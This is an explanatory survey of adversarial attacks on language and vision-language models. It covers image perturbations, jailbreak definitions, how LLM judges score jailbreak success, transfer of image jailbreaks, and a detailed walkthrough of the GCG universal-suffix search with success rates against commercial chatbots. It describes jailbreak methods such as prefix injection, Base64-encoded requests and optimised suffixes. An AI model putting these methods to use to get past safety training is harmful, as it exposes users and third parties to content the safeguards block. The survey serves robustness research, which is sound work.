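# Adversarial examples for large language models: universal suffixes, jailbreaks and the effect of scale

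## What adversarial examples are and whether jailbreaks count

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a machine learning model behave wrongly. The best-known examples are photographs altered too faintly for a person to notice, which an image classifier (a program that assigns labels to pictures) then labels wrongly with high confidence. In 2023 researchers extended the idea to chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which developers train to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to produce output its training was meant to prevent. Researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks are adversarial examples. The answer matters in practice because a decade of work on images produced defences and testing methods that rely on features of the image problem, some of which chatbots lack.

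### The image classifier

A digital picture is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A classifier combines these numbers, layer by layer, using internal settings called weights, to produce a score for each possible label. A loss function measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and its gradient lists how fast the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight or pixel value. In training, developers compute the gradient with respect to the weights and adjust the weights to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the picture so that the loss rises.

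Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the cost. ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every pixel value therefore moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the cost. The attacker adds the resulting perturbation η to the picture and feeds the model x + η. A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The max norm, used here, is the largest change to any single value, so a bound of ε means that no value moves by more than ε.

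The demonstration used a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can record. The altered photograph looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the perturbation alone "nematode" rather than "gibbon", with 8.2% confidence.

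A tiny change to each pixel can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. In a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, a perturbation that follows the sign of each weight shifts the sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the sum shifts by 7, although no single input moves by more than 0.007. Random noise of the same size doesn't do this because its positive and negative effects cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and their tests on handwritten digits fit that view. With a larger ε that still left the digits easy for people to read, one network got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs paired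 with the correct responses, cut that error to 17.9% for the same kind of network. Training with random noise instead left it at 86.2%.

This work led to a narrow definition, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states formally. Given a natural input x and a measure of distance D, a second input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. Keeping x′ close to x makes it safe to assume that the correct label has not changed. Without the bound, an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the right answer. The bound also lets researchers measure robustness by finding the worst loss that any x′ within ε can cause and averaging it over many inputs. They can then compare two defences at the same ε.

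The broad definition, from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), covers any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues adopted it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), while noting that the literature had no consistent definition. They doubted that real attackers need to hide their changes. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can evade a copyright detector by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and viewers will tolerate the result. Gilmer and colleagues therefore sorted attackers by how much freedom they have, from those limited to undetectable changes to those who can submit any input. In between are attackers whose input must preserve the original content, look unsuspicious, or carry a required payload, such as working malware.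 Most image research kept to small changes, but someone attacking a chatbot can usually type anything.

### What changes with a chatbot

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it answers by predicting one token after another. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The part of fine-tuning that teaches refusal is called safety training.

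A pixel's value can change very slightly, but a token can only be replaced with a different token, and a reader can nearly always see the change. Attackers who target text have therefore stopped trying to make their changes invisible. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the user's request intact and added an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) had chosen to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request.

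An attacker with white-box access can see a model's weights and compute gradients, while one with black-box access sees only the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's probabilities or only the finished text. A universal attack is a single perturbation or suffix that works on many different inputs. An attack transfers if it is built on one model and also works on another, so someone can prepare an attack on a freely downloadable model and use it on a commercial product whose weights are secret. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal.

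Jailbreaks differ from adversarial images less in visibility than in what determines the correct answer. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the input, so a panda should get "panda" and a gibbon "gibbon". But if a language model should never give out certain instructions, it should refuse however the user words the request, so there is no reason to require the wording to stay close to some original.

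Zou and colleagues count this as an advantage. Researchers who attacked document classifiers had to limit themselves to changes such as swapping in synonyms, so that the text's true category stayed the same. That constraint doesn't apply to attacks on a chatbot that refuses requests, and Zou and colleagues call the resulting threat model (the statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may do) "substantially more clear-cut".

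Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, start from the same fact and reach a gloomier conclusion. They grant that a bound on pixels never captured real security, but it was a necessary condition for robustness and gave everyone the same test. Without a bound, one team may measure a defence against twenty-token suffixes and another against long conversations full of flattery, so their success rates can't be compared. Attackers may even fine-tune the model. For a classifier, allowing this would make the test pointless, because anyone can fine-tune a classifier until it is useless. But a chatbot's attacker only wants the forbidden information and does not care what else breaks.

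These views conflict less than they seem to, because Zou and colleagues ask whether a given attack is legitimate, while Rando and colleagues ask whether anyone can compare one result with another. But Rando and colleagues also give examples that complicate the rule that harmful output should never occur, which is simple only if everyone can recognise harmful output. A user can ask a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has just typed, in which case the harmful output reveals no new weakness. A user can also split a harmful project into questions that are each innocent.

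### Scoring harm

A program can score an attack on a classifier by comparing two labels. Scoring a jailbreak requires reading the answer and deciding whether it is harmful, and Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers have tried several substitutes. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) searched the output for words on a list of toxic terms, a test that is easy to run but covers little of what could be harmful. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model made a reasonable attempt at the request, and accepted that deciding this might take human judgement. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sorted answers into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases, such as a bath bomb recipe given in reply to a question about explosives.

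Most evaluations now use another language model, the judge, to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. In the notation of *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, the attacker turns a harmful request P into a disguised prompt, the model returns a response R, and the jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) is true. The judge sees the original request rather than the disguised prompt, because the disguise may have made the request unrecognizable.

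Judges make errors, and some of these favour the attack or the defence. Rando and colleagues list cases in which a judge counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even when the content is harmless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge as well as the model. A defence that contains a filter resembling the judge will score almost perfectly while missing whatever the judge misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found that good scores on ordinary harmful text did not carry over to the outputs of attacked models, which can be garbled, or to models whose style was not in the judge's validation data. Published attack success rates for jailbreaks therefore contain a measurement error that the equivalent rates for images do not.

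### Three cases and four criteria

Whether jailbreaks count as adversarial examples depends on which features of the panda image are essential to the definition. Four candidates recur in the literature: the attacker's intent, a small change to the input, a clear error by the model, and discovery by optimisation, meaning an automated search for the input that best serves the attacker's goal.

| | Panda image | Optimised suffix | Role-play prompt |
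|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to cause wrong behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small change | Yes, no value moves by more than 0.007 | In part: the request stays intact, but the added tokens are plain to see | No, the attacker wraps the request in a story |
| Clear error | Yes, the animal is a panda | Depends on a judgement of harm | Depends on a judgement of harm |
| Found by optimisation | Yes, with one gradient step | Yes, with a search over tokens | Usually no, a person writes it |

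All three are adversarial examples under the broad definition if "mistake" includes breaking a developer's rule, which is debatable. Wei and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from the attacks in the older literature because jailbreaks draw out unsafe capabilities rather than cause errors, and they note that jailbroken answers often looked informative and accurate. Unlike GoogLeNet, which misidentified what was in the photograph, a jailbroken chatbot can give a correct explanation and be wrong only in failing to refuse.

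Under the narrow definition, the panda image counts as an adversarial example, but the role-play prompt does not because it is too large a change. The suffix arguably counts, since it is a limited addition to a fixed request. It has no bound that guarantees the correct answer stays the same, but it does not need one. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) draws a similar contrast between attacks on language models, which mostly exploit meaning, syntax and context, and attacks on vision and speech models, which often rely on changes people cannot perceive.

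Neither definition mentions optimisation, yet some researchers use it to decide which attacks count as adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues (2023) call their own inputs adversarial because they optimised them for a specific unwanted outcome, and distinguish them from "social-engineering" attacks that trick a model into playing a harmful role. But the same paper also calls a malicious user's hand-written jailbreak prompt an adversarial example. The distinction has also become harder to apply since then. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) divides jailbreaks into token-level attacks, which search over individual tokens, and prompt-level attacks, which use readable instructions. People write some of these readable prompts, and language models produce others by repeatedly proposing, testing and refining them. A role-play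 prompt can thus be the product of a search, and the model receives the same text however the attacker found it.

Nasr and colleagues count jailbreaks as instances of "the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers have studied for a decade. They say the same of prompt injections, in which a third party plants text in material a model reads in order to redirect the model against its user. They group these problems together because a defence against any of them is only as good as its performance against the strongest attacker who knows how it works. They do note one large difference, which is that algorithms that needed little compute beat anything a person could devise against image classifiers, while expert humans regularly succeeded against chatbots where the algorithms had failed.

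### Why hand-written jailbreaks work

The sum of tiny changes that fooled GoogLeNet cannot fully explain adversarial examples if people can get around a language model's training by writing plausible English. Wei and colleagues proposed two other explanations, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In an attack they call prefix injection, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a particular cheerful phrase. The model complies because the instruction is harmless in itself, and in its training text a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 no longer produced the harmful answers.

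The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training, so a model gains abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 could read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and symbols, and followed some encoded requests that they refused in plain English. Their safety training had probably never included requests in that form.

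The best support for the two ideas is that Wei and colleagues used them to design new attacks that succeeded on over 96% of the requests tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. A later paper, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), reports further evidence for mismatched generalisation from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can withstand one at a time. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from what developers train for, whatever the model's size, and a more capable model may have more abilities that its safety training does not cover.

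*A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, a post on Jacob Pfau's LessWrong shortform, drops both usual terms and divides attacks by what they exploit. Cognition attacks exploit the way a model's generally useful circuits can combine pathologically when an attacker controls a long enough input. The panda perturbation and GCG suffixes belong here. Generalisation attacks exploit cases where the developers' training data did not settle what the model should do. In the post's example, a user asks for help with a bomb and says that someone will kill them if they do not get it, and training on ordinary questions and answers does not determine the right reply.

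Under this division, rewording or filtering inputs should disrupt many cognition attacks but do little against generalisation attacks. More ordinary training data should steadily reduce generalisation attacks, with a less certain effect on the others. The post offers no experiments to test these predictions, and the division is not sharp. The post lists Base64 as a cognition attack, whereas Wei and colleagues treat it as the leading example of a gap in training. Both descriptions are reasonable, so the scheme is more useful for choosing a defence to try than for assigning every attack to a single category.

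### What carries over from images

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, give a formula that makes the practical stakes easier to see. The quantity of interest is the greatest damage that a permitted change can do:

δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x̃))

C(x) is the set of permitted inputs, f is the model, and d measures how much the output changes. An attack gives a lower bound on δ* because it demonstrates some damage. A certificate gives an upper bound because it is a mathematical proof that no permitted change can do more damage than that. For an image classifier, C(x) contains every picture within ε of the original, and d measures whether the label changed. For a chatbot, C(x) is all possible text, and d depends on someone's view of harm.

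Robustness certificates need a bounded C(x), so they don't carry over to jailbreaks. Adversarial training does, but in a weaker form. Developers of image models can search at each step for a damaging perturbation within ε and train on it, while chatbot developers mostly train on attacks they already know. Researchers can also check the test of an image defence by running an attack with no size limit. This attack must succeed, because the attacker can substitute another picture, so if the defence appears to survive, the test is faulty. The same check doesn't work for language models. Schwinn and colleagues observed that automated attacks on these models often failed even without limits, so a failed attack is poor evidence that a model is robust.

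Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to beat, apply to chatbots as well as image classifiers, whichever definition of adversarial examples one prefers. Carlini and colleagues made them central to their 2019 advice on images, and Nasr and colleagues applied them to chatbots, using human attackers as well as algorithms. Chatbots also give defenders text that a second model can screen, whereas image classifiers return only a label. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results from such filters.

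Their main proposal is to study smaller problems, which would restore some of the lost precision. A study could test whether an attack makes a model print a slur, which a program can detect without a judge, or measure how much the attack raises the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing. Developers could also fine-tune a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives one hidden input. Researchers would then know in advance that a successful attack exists, so they could attribute any failure to find it to the search algorithm.

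Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that studying a toy problem would not have revealed the simple rewordings that jailbroke most leading models of the time. People discovered these by hand after automated attacks had missed them. Products also surround the model with filters and monitoring that a simplified test leaves out. Rando and colleagues want each paper to state its purpose. A demonstration that a deployed chatbot can cause harm is useful even if "harm" stays vague, but a claim of scientific progress on robustness needs a problem defined precisely enough for others to repeat the measurement.

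## Why images were easier to attack than text

In early 2023 people were already jailbreaking chatbots by hand. It was less clear whether an algorithm could make a safety-trained chatbot misbehave, the way a single gradient step had made GoogLeNet misclassify an image. Carlini and colleagues tested this in June 2023, first with text attacks, which mostly failed, and then with image attacks, which succeeded.

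### Text attacks and a test with known answers

The text experiments used two existing algorithms. ARCA changes an input one token at a time, while GBDA uses gradients to adjust the probability of each possible token. Each could insert 30 tokens into the user's side of a harmless conversation, and an attack succeeded if the model then produced a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. Targeting only the start of the reply reduced the computation needed, because the algorithm did not have to compute gradients through every token of a long reply. A short target was enough because a model that began with harmful words tended to continue in the same way.

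The chat format made the task harder than the one ARCA was designed for. Chat software adds a marker after the user's message to open the model's turn, so an attacker never controls the last tokens before the reply. With the adversarial tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with neither chat nor safety training. Its success rate was 61% on a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to be safe, and 8% on Vicuna, a LLaMA-based chatbot fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. GBDA's rates on the same three models were 16%, 10% and 1%. Placing the tokens before the question lowered the Vicuna rates to 6% for ARCA and 0% for GBDA.

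These numbers could mean that Vicuna was robust, or that the algorithms were too weak to find the inputs that would break it. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built problems known to have a solution, using GPT-2 because it is small enough to search by brute force.

They started with snippets of Wikipedia text that nearly always lead to the same next token. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama". They then tried up to a million different token sequences in front of each snippet and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. A rare context can change the output, as when the text before "Barack" contains an open square bracket and GPT-2 may close the bracket instead. The researchers used outputs of this kind, with a probability of about one in a million, as targets. An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the target, even if it wasn't the one found by brute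 force.

ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

The result matters because claims that a model is robust usually rest on failed attacks. An attack that finds an existing solution 11% of the time will fail on 89% of vulnerable models and on all robust ones, so its failure is little evidence that a model is robust. The test used GPT-2 and harmless target tokens, so it did not show that Vicuna was vulnerable. But algorithms that missed most of the known solutions on GPT-2, the easier model to attack, could not establish that Vicuna had none.

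### From pixels to words

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Image input for GPT-4 was not yet generally available, so Carlini and colleagues attacked three open models with a similar design: Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter.

A language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, which it looks up in a table. For an image, a vision encoder such as CLIP first turns the pixels into a numerical summary. A projection, which is a smaller network or a single layer, then converts the summary into vectors of the same length as token embeddings. The language model processes these vectors, called "soft tokens", alongside the embeddings of the user's words. LLaVA uses a single linear layer as its projection and MiniGPT-4 uses a larger module, while LLaMA-Adapter feeds in the visual information through extra learned prompts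 inside the language model.

Every step in this chain is smooth, so an attacker with white-box access can compute how a small change to any pixel would alter the probability of any reply. The attacker chooses the opening words of the answer, y₁ to y_T, and looks for an image x that makes this loss small:

L(x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, q)

Here q is the user's text, and p is the probability the model gives each target token when the earlier target tokens are already in place. Supplying those earlier tokens lets the attacker score the whole opening in one pass through the model. The loss is low when the model is likely to begin its response with exactly the chosen words.

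The standard way to lower it is projected gradient descent (PGD). In its most common form, the attacker repeats this update to the perturbation δ:

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε)

The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε. PGD takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. The sign in front of α is negative because the attacker wants to make a chosen answer more likely, whereas the panda attack made the correct answer less likely. The clip, which is the "projection" in PGD's name, returns any pixel value that has changed by more than ε to the limit. It is unrelated to the projection inside the model. With α at 0.01 and ε at 0.02, a pixel value of 0.50 could fall to 0.49 and then 0.48, but no further. Carlini and colleagues started from images of random noise and ran at most 500 steps. They set ε so high that the limit hardly mattered,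 and measured afterwards how much each image had changed.

PGD works well on pixels because the attacker can take small steps in the direction given by the gradient. Each step improves the loss a little, and hundreds of steps add up. With text, the gradient may point to a small change in a token's embedding, but there is almost never another token at that spot. The nearest replacement is some distance away, where the gradient may no longer be reliable, and the effect of the replacement depends on all the other tokens. An image avoids this problem because its projection can produce vectors that match no word in the vocabulary.

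The image attack succeeded on every model in 100% of attempts. The researchers measured the change to each image by its ℓ₂ distortion, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The mean distortion was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for two versions of Mini GPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. The other models' means were about three to four and a half times LLaVA's, although the paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable. In a separate demonstration, a model answered a request for a vile letter to a neighbour with a polite complaint, but wrote a stream of abuse when given an adversarial image.

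Mini GPT-4 offers the most informative comparison because it uses Vicuna as its language model, with the weights unchanged. Nearly all the text attacks on Vicuna had failed, but the image attacks succeeded every time. Vicuna's safety training had therefore not removed the harmful behaviour, and some input vectors could still trigger it.

From this and the GPT-2 test, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed against safety-trained models. The evidence was inconclusive because an image can produce vectors that don't correspond to any string of words. Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture with GCG, an attack they published later in 2023.

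### Image jailbreaks rarely transfer

All of these image attacks were white-box, so they would threaten commercial products only if they transferred. Two other papers from 2023 gave early hints that transfer would be difficult. Qi and colleagues found that one image could jailbreak a model on many requests, but on other models it only made the output more toxic. Bailey and colleagues optimised images against two models at once, for goals other than jailbreaking, and could not get them to transfer.

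Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models. They used more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves, with different vision encoders, language models and training data. For each attack, they optimised a single universal image to make a model give harmful answers to a whole set of requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored whether the answers to new requests were both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions.

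Every image optimized against a single model jailbroke that model, usually in fewer than 500 steps, but none worked on any other model, even one that shared its vision encoder or language model. Attacking several models at once usually improves transfer between image classifiers, but it didn't help here. Images optimized against eight models jailbroke all eight and none outside the group, and took about as many steps to optimize as images for one model.

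Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for easier cases, and found partial transfer between near-copies:

- When models started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data, an image built on one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The attacked model itself scored about 87.5%.
- An image built on a model after one pass through its training data still had some effect on slightly later versions of that model. After three passes the score was about 40%, close to the 30% that the model reached with no attack.
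- An attack on eight close relatives of a target transferred almost perfectly, with one exception. It failed when the target's developers had trained the projection by itself before training it together with the language model.

The exception led the researchers to suspect the projection, since training it separately amounts to starting it from a different point. They also suggested that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. A 20-token suffix can take roughly 10¹⁰⁰ forms, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels can take about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. With so many solutions, the optimiser may find one that depends on peculiarities of the attacked models, which would also explain why eight models were no harder to break than one.

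Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and an earlier paper by Niu and colleagues had reported some. But Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the earlier paper counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, including nonsense, and gave no results for the same requests without the attack. When they put one of its showcase requests to the target model without an image, the model wrote almost the same harmful answer.

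Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed a more general explanation. Two networks can give the same output for every input even if their internal representations are rotated relative to each other. Any change to the input then affects both outputs equally. But suppose an attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal representation. If w is the weights that turn the representation into an output and Q is the rotation, the first network's output shifts by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If Q is random and the representation has H dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first. For 4,096 dimensions that is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the opposite direction.

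On this account, text is an input that language models share, while an image acts more like a change to a model's internal representation, because each model's projection encodes images in its own way. Several experiments fit this explanation. Text suffixes optimised on two vision-language models transferred to others, although success ranged from 0% to 100%. Sequences of vectors fed directly into a language model in place of tokens mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, but worked across fine-tuned versions of the same model. When Gupta and colleagues bypassed the projection and optimised the vectors it passes to the language model, the attack transferred, which also suggests that the projection is the obstacle.

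The explanation is less certain for other model designs. In 2024, Rando and other researchers independently failed to transfer image jailbreaks between Chameleon models, which handle images and text together from the start instead of attaching a vision encoder to a finished language model. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these models also represent images in incompatible ways, but did not test this.

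### Commercial models: wrong descriptions and broken refusals

Some later papers report success rates above 90% against commercial vision-language models, but most of them measure whether an altered picture makes a model describe the wrong thing. A model can do that without breaking any safety rule, so these rates don't necessarily contradict the points above.

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered one picture until several open CLIP encoders gave it nearly the same embedding as a second, unrelated picture. They changed no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then asked a commercial model to caption both pictures, and counted a success if a judge model gave the captions a similarity score above 0.3. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues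 (2026) published an improved method that averages the gradient over many crops of the picture, and ran both methods on newer models.

| Model asked to describe the picture | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |
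| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |

Newer models were not consistently harder to attack. The 2025 method did much worse on the GPT-6 models than on GPT-4o, but much better on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on the older Claude models. The two papers used different judges, so small differences between their results are unreliable, but these differences are large.

The threshold for success was also low. A stricter measure required the model's description to contain every keyword people had assigned to the second picture. On that measure, the 2025 method scored 13% on GPT-4o, and the 2026 method scored 20% on GPT-6 Astra and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhao and colleagues report that their main results rest on 100 pairs of pictures, and that every method they tried was weak against the two GPT-6 models when pixel values could change by at most 4. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) likewise found direct transfer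 less effective on commercial models, and combined several open models and varied versions of each picture to attack GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4.

These attacks probably transfer because they only need to change what the vision encoder recognises. Encoders trained on similar pictures learn to recognise similar objects, so a change that makes several of them detect a dog is likely to do the same to another. The language model then describes a dog as usual. An image that defeats refusal has to make the language model do something its developers trained it to avoid, and has to do so through a projection that the attacker has never seen.

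Measured success at overcoming refusals is much lower. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) built one image using an open model and tried it on three small commercial models. The attack succeeded 39% of the time on GPT-4.1 nano, 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 16% on Claude 3 Haiku, an average of 32%. With no attack, the same models complied with 20% of the requests. The image may account for less than the 12-point difference, because the attack also reworded the requests. On open models, rewording alone succeeded 41% of the time on average for one set of requests, compared with 72% when the image was added. The commercial test also left out the most harmful requests. On the same three commercial models, the method that Qi and colleagues published in 2023 succeeded 11% of the time, less than the 20% with no attack.

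*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains over an older image attack of about 25 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the researchers trained small predictors on the target models' own responses, so the result does not measure transfer alone.

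## How universal text suffixes are found and why they transfer

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, found working text attacks where earlier algorithms had mostly failed. The gradient doesn't reliably predict which token swaps will work, so GCG uses it only to shortlist them. It then runs the model on hundreds of the shortlisted swaps to find the most effective one.

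### The search

The attacker adds a suffix of arbitrary tokens to a request and chooses the opening words of the model's reply. The loss L is the negative log-probability of that opening, as in the image attacks, with a suffix in place of the picture. Zou and colleagues chose an opening that agrees to the request and repeats its content. A complete answer would have been too narrow a target, because many answers would work and each fits only one request. The word "Sure" alone would have been too broad, because a suffix instructing the model to ignore the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely.

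GCG represents the token at each position as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the current token is 1 and all the others are 0. The model multiplies this vector by its embedding table, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry. Let gᵢ be that gradient at position i. Replacing token a with token b should then change the loss by about

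gᵢ[b] − gᵢ[a]

Since gᵢ[a] is the same for every replacement, the most promising tokens are those with the most negative gᵢ[b]. One backward pass through the model gives the estimate for every possible swap. Because these estimates can be badly wrong, each step of GCG also checks a sample of them:

1. Compute the gradient and shortlist the k most promising tokens at each position.
2. Make B copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
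3. Run the model on all B copies and compute the exact loss of each.
4. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again from there.

As a harmless example, suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss baking and the target is "Sure, here is a bread recipe". At first the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01 and, after "Sure", gives the remaining words a combined probability of 0.36. The whole target therefore has a probability of 0.0036, and the loss is 5.63. A suffix with 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 640,000 single swaps. Zou and colleagues shortlist k = 256 tokens for each position, which leaves 5,120 swaps, and test B = 512 at each step, about a tenth of the shortlist.

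Suppose the gradient predicts that a swap at position 3 will lower the loss by 2.0 and one at position 14 by 0.8. When the model runs on both, the first swap raises the loss to 5.9, while the second triples the probability of "Sure" to 0.03 and so lowers the loss to 4.53. If none of the other 510 modified copies of the suffix does better, GCG keeps the swap at position 14.

A 500-step run of GCG on one model takes 256,000 evaluations, whereas testing every swap at every step would take 320 million. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) counted 513,000 evaluations for a run on two models, which is 256,000 per model plus one gradient computation per step for each. They estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image classifier.

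GCG combines older techniques. *HotFlip* (2017) used a gradient of this kind to find single-character changes that fooled text classifiers. As Zou and colleagues describe it, HotFlip always made the swap with the best estimate, so in the example it would have chosen position 3 and made the loss worse. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) looked for prompts that would draw factual knowledge out of language models, and was not intended as an attack. Its algorithm does check candidates by running the model, but it picks one position at each step and tests replacements only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions.

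That small difference matters a lot on hard problems. With the same number of evaluations per step, GCG made Vicuna-7B print an exact harmful string 88% of the time, while AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 57% and 3%.

### One suffix for many requests

To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for several requests, each with its own target opening. If s is the suffix and xⱼ is the j-th request, GCG looks for the s that minimises

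Σⱼ Lⱼ(xⱼ followed by s)

GCG adds up the gradients from all the requests, after limiting the size of each so that no single request dominates. A token swap that helps with one request but harms the others will usually increase the total loss, so GCG is unlikely to keep it. The search starts with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with the full set. GCG can also sum over several models, as long as they divide text into the same tokens.

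Zou and colleagues built a test set called AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours, which are instructions that a safety-trained model should refuse. They optimised one suffix on 25 behaviours and tested it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of the new behaviours for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, a weaker search method, also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama-2.

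To attack commercial models, whose weights they could not see, they built two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and a third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They made a fourth by joining the first three end to end. In the last column of the table, a behaviour counts as a success if any of the four suffixes worked on it.

| Success over 388 behaviours | No suffix | Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of the four |
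|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude-1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for some models, such as a success rate of up to 84% on GPT-3.5. The 66% for PaLM-2 is somewhat inflated, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies and counted the attack as a success if any one of them complied. The high figures in the last column depend on several tries, and no single short suffix worked on even half of the behaviours for any of these models.

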